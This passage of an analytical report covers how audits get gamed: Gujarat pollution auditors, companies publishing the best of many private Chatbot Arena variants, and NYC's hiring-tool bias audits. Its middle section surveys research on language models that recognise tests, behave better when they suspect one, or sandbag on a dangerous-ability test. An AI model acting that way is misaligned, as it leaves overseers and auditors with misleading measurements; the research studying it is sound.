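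The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group than in the comparison group, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. Part of this difference depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, because they had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*,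 published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network.

### What carries over to AI audits

The comparison of each audit firm with itself gives the result most likely to apply to AI audits, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. The same people, with the same skills, reported differently when someone other than the client chose them, paid them and checked their work. An auditor of AI systems faces the same pressure if its client can replace it.

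It is less clear which part of the reform to copy. Duflo and colleagues tested it as a package and argue that the parts depend on one another. A flat fee from a central pool does little good if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay without backchecks gives auditors no reason to be more accurate. Reported pollution under the reform jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised it. An AI scheme that changed only who pays the auditor might not have a similar effect.

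Backchecks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Dust has a unit, a legal limit and a standard instrument, so a second engineer can measure the first one's error. But two honest auditors of a hiring tool can reach different impact ratios because they chose different outcomes or datasets. A scheme that paid AI auditors for accuracy would first have to specify which outcomes and datasets to use. The second auditor would also need unannounced access to the system that customers use, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could sample gas from the chimney.

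Backchecks are also limited to catching false numbers. In the hiring example, a second auditor using the same metric would get the vendor's improved ratio of 0.875 and confirm the pass. So although the Gujarat reform is a good model for dealing with auditors who invent or distort results, it is a poor model for dealing with metric gaming.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Backchecks don't catch selective reporting either, because the test the company hands over is genuine. The most detailed evidence of this practice in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that started in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. The scale is similar to the one used in chess. A model that leads another by 100 points wins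 about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 wins barely more than half.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. A company could enter private variants anonymously, see how each one scored and release only its favourite. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

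Suppose all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good. Each would still have received a slightly different rating, because each faced different voters and opponents. If these errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one variant's error is below x standard deviations is Φ(x), the area under the curve to the left of x. The chance that all 27 errors are below x is

Φ(x)^27.

This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.975, which puts x at 1.95. So the luckiest of the 27 has an even chance of exceeding its true rating by at least 1.95 standard deviations, and the average excess is about 2.0.

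The standard deviation of a model's score depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operator they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points. The operator, now called Arena, disputed the paper and estimated that 50 private tests give an advantage of around 11 points after 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.

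| Equally good variants tested | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | In points, if one is 11 | In points, if one is 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

These gains are modest, but the gaps between nearby models on the leaderboard are often smaller. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B.

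Arena replied that the copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the better of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. Arena's criticism of the paper's simulation was stronger. Singh and colleagues give the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, which cannot both be true of the same simulation. As Arena pointed out, the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

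Real variants of a model do differ, so choosing the highest scorer is partly a sensible way to find the better one. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. New votes will eventually remove the part of such a lead that is due to luck, but not a real advantage with Arena's voters, even if that advantage doesn't extend to other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, with no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that a company can train for a particular test, but it doesn't measure how many points that would add on the leaderboard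 itself.

An auditee could use the same kind of selection in an ordinary fairness audit. Suppose a hiring tool's true gap is 0.18, above the tolerance of 0.10, and the vendor draws 27 samples of 400 applications. With a typical chance error of about 0.04, the smallest gap among the samples will average about 0.10. The vendor can report that sample without falsifying any answers.

### What the leaderboard's operator changed

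The private variants attracted attention partly because of a separate dispute over Llama 4. Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters but released a different one, so the first score did not measure the released model. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models. The operator also added the released version to the leaderboard.

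In response to Singh and colleagues, Arena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could test several variants. It said Cohere itself had run nine pre-release tests since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also stressed that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison found the response disappointing because it did not address the paper's central point, that companies could pick which variant to release after seeing the scores.

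Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. In September, LMArena (2025), as the operator then called itself, published a broader but vaguer policy. Any model tested anonymously before release would have a "preliminary" score until it received "enough" fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let companies show a model on the site shortly before release if they confirmed in writing that it was identical to the one they would release. Arena removes the model if that turns out to be false.

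The preliminary label is a small evidence-sufficiency check, because a score based on private testing doesn't count in full until new evidence supports it. The label handles lucky scores well, and the written confirmation addresses switched models. But Arena still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. Without the unpublished scores, outsiders can't tell whether a model came first out of two or first out of thirty. Private testing has become routine, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

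### Telling a test from real use

Auditors in Gujarat made appointments, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. A language model might likewise behave better during a test if it can distinguish the test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The term refers to a measurable difference in the model's answers or internal activity and need not imply anything like human awareness.

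Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models to tell them apart. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company outscored that company's older ones.

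These figures depend heavily on the method. Every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge rated records of Claude's work as more like real use than records of GPT's or Gemini's, and which model the record came from accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The choice of question could change a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, over half the gap between the best and worst of the twelve models. The records of real use also came from public collections and may not resemble what any one company's customers do.

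More importantly, the models were answering a direct question. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks such as "this looks like a test". In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), such remarks appeared in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports rates near zero for most open models, even in scenarios designed to tempt a model into harming its operator.

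Other tests produce far higher rates. Li and colleagues cite a developer's report in which such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate varies with the model, the scenario and the stage of training, so no single rate applies to language models in general.

A model may also distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with a probe, a simple formula that reads a property from a model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But on 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test. A strong internal signal on a given prompt also did not reliably predict whether the model would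 mention a test.

This might mean that models often recognise tests silently, or only that they respond to how test questions look, since these tend to share tidy wording and fixed formats. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that when format and purpose were varied separately, probes responded overwhelmingly to format. Heidari and colleagues compared ordinary chats with benchmark questions, so some of their signal could come from format too. The distinction matters less to an auditor than it seems to, because a model that behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like an exam would still give misleading results in an audit made of exam questions.

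Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't always stop it from identifying the situation as a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were serving real users still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were being tested.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises it is being audited will produce a misleading result only if it also acts on that recognition. To test this, researchers try to change whether the model recognises the audit while keeping the task the same.

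Some experiments edit the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two of them. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested, which changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on their answers. The studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so both may well be right. It is also possible that the remarks are often by-products, in which case deleting them would leave their cause in place.

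Other experiments alter a model's internal activity directly, a technique known as steering. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified activity associated with recognising a test in several open models, then increased or decreased it. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduced remarks about testing and increased misaligned behaviour. This is consistent with the model behaving better because it suspected a test. However, a feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice a harmful request, so test recognition may not explain the whole change.

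A third approach changes what the model has learned. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families on about 106 million tokens (word fragments) of text describing how evaluations usually look. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, and could do so even when they didn't mention being tested. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, including papers about evaluations, so a company could raise its models' safety scores this way unintentionally.

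*Propensities Please* (2026) found the largest effect. It trained a model on invented documents that gave it a particular belief about oversight, then measured how often the model sandbagged, or deliberately did badly, on a test of dangerous abilities. Across six versions of the scenario, the rate rose from 47% to 86% after the training. The model never sandbagged in a plain version without the dangerous-ability test, before or after the training, so the training had not simply made it worse at everything. The experiment shows that a belief about oversight can substantially change a test result, but it did not measure how many models acquire such a belief in normal training.

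The direction of the change also depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks about safety tests from remarks about ability tests, and finds that models comply with the request more often when they make remarks about ability tests. An average over both kinds could look small because the two effects partly cancel out. An auditor therefore can't assume that recognizing a test always makes the auditee look better. A model that suspects a safety test may refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have carried out, while one that thinks the scenario is a harmless exercise may behave worse than it would with real users.

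An audit can therefore mislead even without fraud, selective reporting or a weak rule, because the model may behave differently with customers than it did under test. Hashes and complete test records wouldn't reveal this, but operational logs might. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Withholding a conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on the model's output mentioning the testing.

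### From cause to frequency

Experiments are a good way to establish causes and the size of their effects. A lottery decided which plants in Gujarat came under the reform, so Duflo and colleagues can attribute the fall in false reports to the reform. Similarly, when researchers alter only a model's training documents and its test scores change, the altered documents must have caused the change.

The Gujarat study comes closest to showing how often any of this happens in audits that organisations commission, because its backchecks under the old system checked ordinary auditors' routine work. But the researchers chose many of the backchecked plants because their auditors also worked under the reform, so the 29% figure does not quite represent the whole region. The AI experiments give no such figure. Singh and colleagues counted private variants on a leaderboard that does not certify anything,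 and the studies of test recognition used prompts and models that the researchers had picked for the purpose. To estimate a rate for AI audits, someone would have to collect a representative set of commissioned audits and measure the same systems again without giving the auditees notice.

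## New York City's mandated audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law has created a public collection of commissioned AI audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Its research team and a second one gathered the published audits and checked their contents. Neither team retested the tools, whereas the engineers in Gujarat measured chimney gases again. Their findings therefore show what the audits covered and left out, but not how many results were false.

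### What the law requires

The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has been responsible for enforcing it since July 2023. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the duty falls on the employer or employment agency, not on the vendor that built the tool. The employer needs an audit less than a year old and a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. Under the text of the law on intro.nyc, a first violation carries a penalty of up to $500, and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

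The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where employers rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. In its *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), DCWP gave an example of overruling in which recruiters choose ten people to interview and the software then removes those it rates a poor fit.

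Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions. The retail chain in the earlier example could argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters judge the applications and the score is only one factor among several. Its operational log shows 8,600 low-scoring applications that no recruiter opened, which would undermine that argument, but the rule doesn't require the chain to submit a log.

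The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped build, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. But DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose one, as plants in Gujarat could before the reform.

### A ratio without a pass mark

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor has to calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the men's impact ratio is 0.50/0.50 = 1 and the women's is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. The auditor makes this calculation for the two sexes, for seven categories of race and ethnicity,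 and for the fourteen combinations of sex with those categories.

American employers pay attention to 0.80 because of the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.80, and it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced one fewer woman.

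The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination. One of its limits is that it does not account for chance. With 100 male and 100 female applicants and selection rates around 45%, a tool that favoured neither sex would still select at least ten more people of one sex than the other about one time in six.

Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum ratio. DCWP says the law requires no specific action in response to the results, though employers remain subject to separate laws against discrimination. In one of the sample audits in DCWP's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144.

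For tools that give scores, like the one in the culture-fit example, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 of the men and 490 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.49/0.51 = 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 25/75 = 0.33, even though the published 0.96 is correct and nobody gamed it.

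### Few employers posted an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers (5%) with an audit report and 13 (3%) with a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted a report.

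An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". For this reason, they explain, the figures can't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An audit might be missing for many reasons, only some of which are violations. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. It might send its notices by email, or have posted everything on a page of its website that the students missed.

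Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that a count of audits would miss. The researchers could not calculate a violation rate without knowing how many employers used covered tools, which the law doesn't require anyone to report. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the findings may not apply to other parts of the job market.

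An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private. Fines for using a tool unlawfully every day total at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination suit can cost much more. A published ratio below 0.80 could be evidence in such a suit. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

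The published results look good, as one would expect if employers were withholding the bad ones. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. They doubt that nearly all the tools in use perform this well, but they can't prove that employers are choosing which results to publish. They know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas, which it may have done to hide the results or because it had stopped using the tool.

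### Invented scores and borrowed data

Gerchick and colleagues built a larger collection by searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and job position separately. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, but the team has released its data and code for others to check.

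The rule normally requires historical data, meaning records from the tool's real use. An auditor can use "test data" instead if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. DCWP has set no standard for significance or requirements for test data, except that the published summary must include an explanation of where the data came from. In the collection, 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the source for the other 9%.

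Some of the test data had no connection with the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from `random.uniform`, a Python function that picks a random number from a range. If every applicant receives a random score, about half of each group will be above the median, and every large group will have an impact ratio close to 1. The result would be the same if the tool were fair, if it rejected every woman, or if it didn't exist. Such a report is paper compliance despite its numbers, so asking for a test report isn't always enough to expose paper compliance. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

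Historical data can also contain little information about a particular employer, because the rule allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

An invented example shows how much pooling can hide:

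| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One employer | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All the other employers | 2,450 of 4,900 | 2,450 of 4,900 | 1.00 |
| Pooled audit | 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,475 of 5,000 | 0.99 |

The first employer can post the pooled figure of 0.99 on its website, although it selects women at half the rate of men when it uses the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

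Wright and colleagues also found identical results in reports from different employers, which they call silent duplicates. All came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling might explain the duplicates, but the reports did not make this clear. They also found employers posting the same report as their vendor, and maintain that each employer must publish a unique one. That position is hard to reconcile with DCWP's rule, which lets several employers rely on the same audit if they provide their historical data.

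A new audit each year does not guarantee new evidence either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

### How often a ratio fell below 0.8

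Although some of these methods favour good results, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. These low ratios appeared only when auditors divided applicants by race or by race and sex together, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed all of them.

This figure seems to contradict the nine low ratios in 386 that Wright and colleagues found, but they were counting single ratios and Gerchick and colleagues were counting whole audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations. If each had a 9/386 chance of being low, independently of the others, the chance of at least one low ratio in an audit would be

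1 − (1 − 9/386)^23 = 0.42.

The calculation shows that much of the difference could come from the two teams counting different units, although ratios within an audit are not really independent and the teams collected different reports.

It also shows why the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. Many of the groups are small, and the ratios of small groups vary a lot by chance. If a tool selects each applicant with a probability of one half, a group of 41 will have a selection rate below 0.40 about one time in ten. The group's impact ratio would then be below 0.80 if the comparison group had a rate of 0.50.

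DCWP dealt with this problem by letting auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary still has to give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. In the reports Wright and colleagues studied, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The exclusion avoids some false alarms, but it removes groups an auditor could have learned about by collecting several years of data.

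### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Auditors can calculate ratios only for applicants whose race and sex they know. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors can't guess the missing information from names, because DCWP forbids inferred data. They must leave these applicants out of the calculation and publish how many there were.

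To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio might move. Let *x* be the number of applicants with missing information. If all of them belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between

selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x),

where "selected" and "applied" count only the applicants known to belong to the group. At the lower limit the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and at the upper limit it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

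The first sample audit in DCWP's rule covers about 2,600 applicants, plus 250 of unknown sex or race. The table is based on the assumption that all 250 lack both. The women's ratio uses men as the comparison group (selection rate 0.480), and the other ratios use white applicants (0.517).

| Group | Selected / applied | Published ratio | Lowest, if all 250 belong to this group | Highest, if all 250 belong to this group | Lowest, if the 250 are spread like the known applicants |
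| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 555 / 1,181 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| Asian | 302 / 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| Black or African American | 170 / 390 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 18 / 41 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.78 | 0.77 |

For example, the lower limit for Black applicants is 170/(390 + 250) = 0.266. Dividing this by the comparison group's rate of 0.517 gives a ratio of 0.51. A ratio above 1 means the group's rate would be higher than the comparison group's. All four published ratios are above 0.80, but three could fall below it if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question.

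Across the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, the lower limit was below 0.80 for 70% of the ratios, including those already below 0.80 as published. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

The last column of the table shows how much the assumption matters. If the 250 are spread in proportion, every group grows by about 10% and every ratio can fall by about 9%, so only ratios already below about 0.88 can fall below the threshold. If all 250 belong to one small group, such as the 41 Native American applicants, that group grows to 291 and its ratio could be almost anything.

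The 70% is best understood as the share of ratios for which the published audit can't rule out a value below 0.80. Neither percentage estimates how many tools have ratios that low. Both lower limits assume that the tool rejected every missing member of the group, which is unlikely. The 70% is even more of a worst case, because the same 250 people can't all be Black and all be Asian. Gerchick and colleagues accept that their main assumption is unlikely to hold, but they also doubt that people who withhold their race or sex resemble those who disclose it.

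Employers already know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, and auditors could use that number to narrow these ranges. Suppose the tool selected 120 of the 250. In the worst case for Black applicants, the 130 it rejected were all Black, which gives a selection rate of 170/520 = 0.327. If the comparison rate stayed the same, the lowest ratio would be 0.63 instead of 0.51. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish the number of unknown applicants selected.

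### Breaches of the law and weaknesses it permits

Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems they found to violations of Local Law 144. The rest can occur in an audit that follows every instruction. Comparing the findings with DCWP's rule and its answers to common questions gives roughly this division:

| Finding | Under the law | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No published audit | Unknown | A breach only if the employer uses a covered tool |
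| No date of first use, in 86% of audits | Probably often a breach | Employers must publish the date, but could do so elsewhere on their websites |
| Impact ratios above 1, in 54% of audits | Apparent breach | The rule compares each group with the most selected one, so 1 is the maximum |
| Randomly generated scores | Doubtful | DCWP sets no requirements for test data, but the rule defines a score as one the tool calculated |
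| Test data despite ample historical data | Breach | The rule allows test data only when historical data is insufficient |
| Pooled data from other employers | Permitted | The employer must have contributed data or be a new user |
| Race or sex unknown for most applicants | Permitted | The summary has to state only how many |
| Scores compared at the median, not the employer's cut-off | Permitted | The rule prescribes the median |
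| Ratio below 0.80 | Permitted | The law sets no minimum |

Most of the breaches are less serious than the problems the rule permits. A missing date or an unusual comparison group makes an audit harder to read, but a pooled audit, which the rule allows, can hide that an employer selects women at half the rate of men. Even if DCWP fined every employer that breaks the rule, the permitted audits would be no more informative.

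Random scores are the hardest to classify. An employer using a tool for the first time may have no historical data, and the rule lets it use test data. But scores from a random-number function are not "calculated by an AEDT" (automated employment decision tool), so an audit that relies on them arguably doesn't meet the rule's definition. DCWP could settle the question by requiring auditors to run test applications through the tool.

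Weaknesses that the law permits also affect what readers conclude from the audits. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor chooses the standard for passing.

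### The Comptroller's audit of the agency

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which they wrote for DCI Consulting Group, the auditor whose reports contained the silent duplicates. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published audits, taken from the lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. It found one case of non-compliance among them, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt, these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and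 public posting.

The 17 violations are only potential ones, and neither account gives the number of companies involved. But if even a quarter of the 17 are real, DCWP missed most of the violations in the documents it reviewed. The 32 companies were also the easiest to check, since all of them had published something. Reviewing them could not reveal an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

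According to DLA Piper, DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it did neither use the workbook nor consult the office when deciding on potential violations. It relied mainly on complaints, yet when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

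Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. An applicant rejected by a tool may not know that it scored her, and she is even less likely to find out that its audit used pooled data. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the agency can open investigations on its own and rarely does.

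DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But it had found only one problem where other reviewers found 17, so it was poorly placed to judge how widespread problems were. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to strengthen its reviews of bias audits, monitor the yearly deadline and make more use of interviews, system documentation and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

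### Enforcement and rules in 2026

The agency has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget and staff. A November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. It describes pending DCWP rules on hidden fees and AI chatbots, but none on bias audits.

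The city's pages show no change to the audit requirements. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives July 2023 as the date the rule took effect. The agency's main page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to the 2021 law, the rule and answers to common questions, and reports no penalties. The lack of any report is weak evidence that DCWP has imposed none, because the page still carries a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. Local Law 25, in the New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

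Changes outside the city may have more effect on whether employers publish their results. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms a group without proof of intent. A low impact ratio is evidence in such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, also removed its guidance on AI in hiring that year, although federal discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which were still in the federal regulations in June 2026.

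New York State moved in the opposite direction in December 2025, when it wrote disparate impact explicitly into its human rights law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns employers that it is risky to keep using a tool when data show that it has a disparate impact. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.60 now faces less risk from federal agencies, but the state law gives rejected applicants a clear basis for a claim. The amendment largely confirmed what New York courts already accepted, so it may add little risk.

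## Surveys of audit reports, auditors and certified firms

New York's rule specifies which figures employers must publish. Developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) and the outside organisations that test them have had much more freedom over what they report. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, found no established standard for reporting who carried out an evaluation, on what terms and with what access. They read 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 to see what each included.

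### Missing items in reports on frontier models

Staufer and colleagues drew up a checklist from 25 earlier papers on evaluation. They then scored each report on nine headings, from 0 for no information to 2 for comprehensive information. All 20 reports gave at least a general overview of the test procedure. Information about the people who ran the tests, and the conditions they worked under, was much rarer:

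| Information | Reports that included it (of 20) |
| --- | --- |
| Reasons for the choice of method | 18 |
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions behind the tests | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Evaluators' access to the model, time and computing power | 7 |
| Peer review or a quality check before publication | 4 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| Selection, payment and conflicts of interest | 3 |
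| Conditions that would make the results out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection and payment said little about the evaluators. They tended to describe the people hired to provide a human baseline, whose performance the evaluators compared with the model's.

These gaps matter because the Gujarat experiment found that auditors reported differently when someone other than the client chose and paid them. Readers of most of these 20 reports can't tell which arrangement applied. The last row of the table is relevant to the retail chain's outdated test report. If that report had stated that a new version would invalidate the results, its readers could have spotted the problem.

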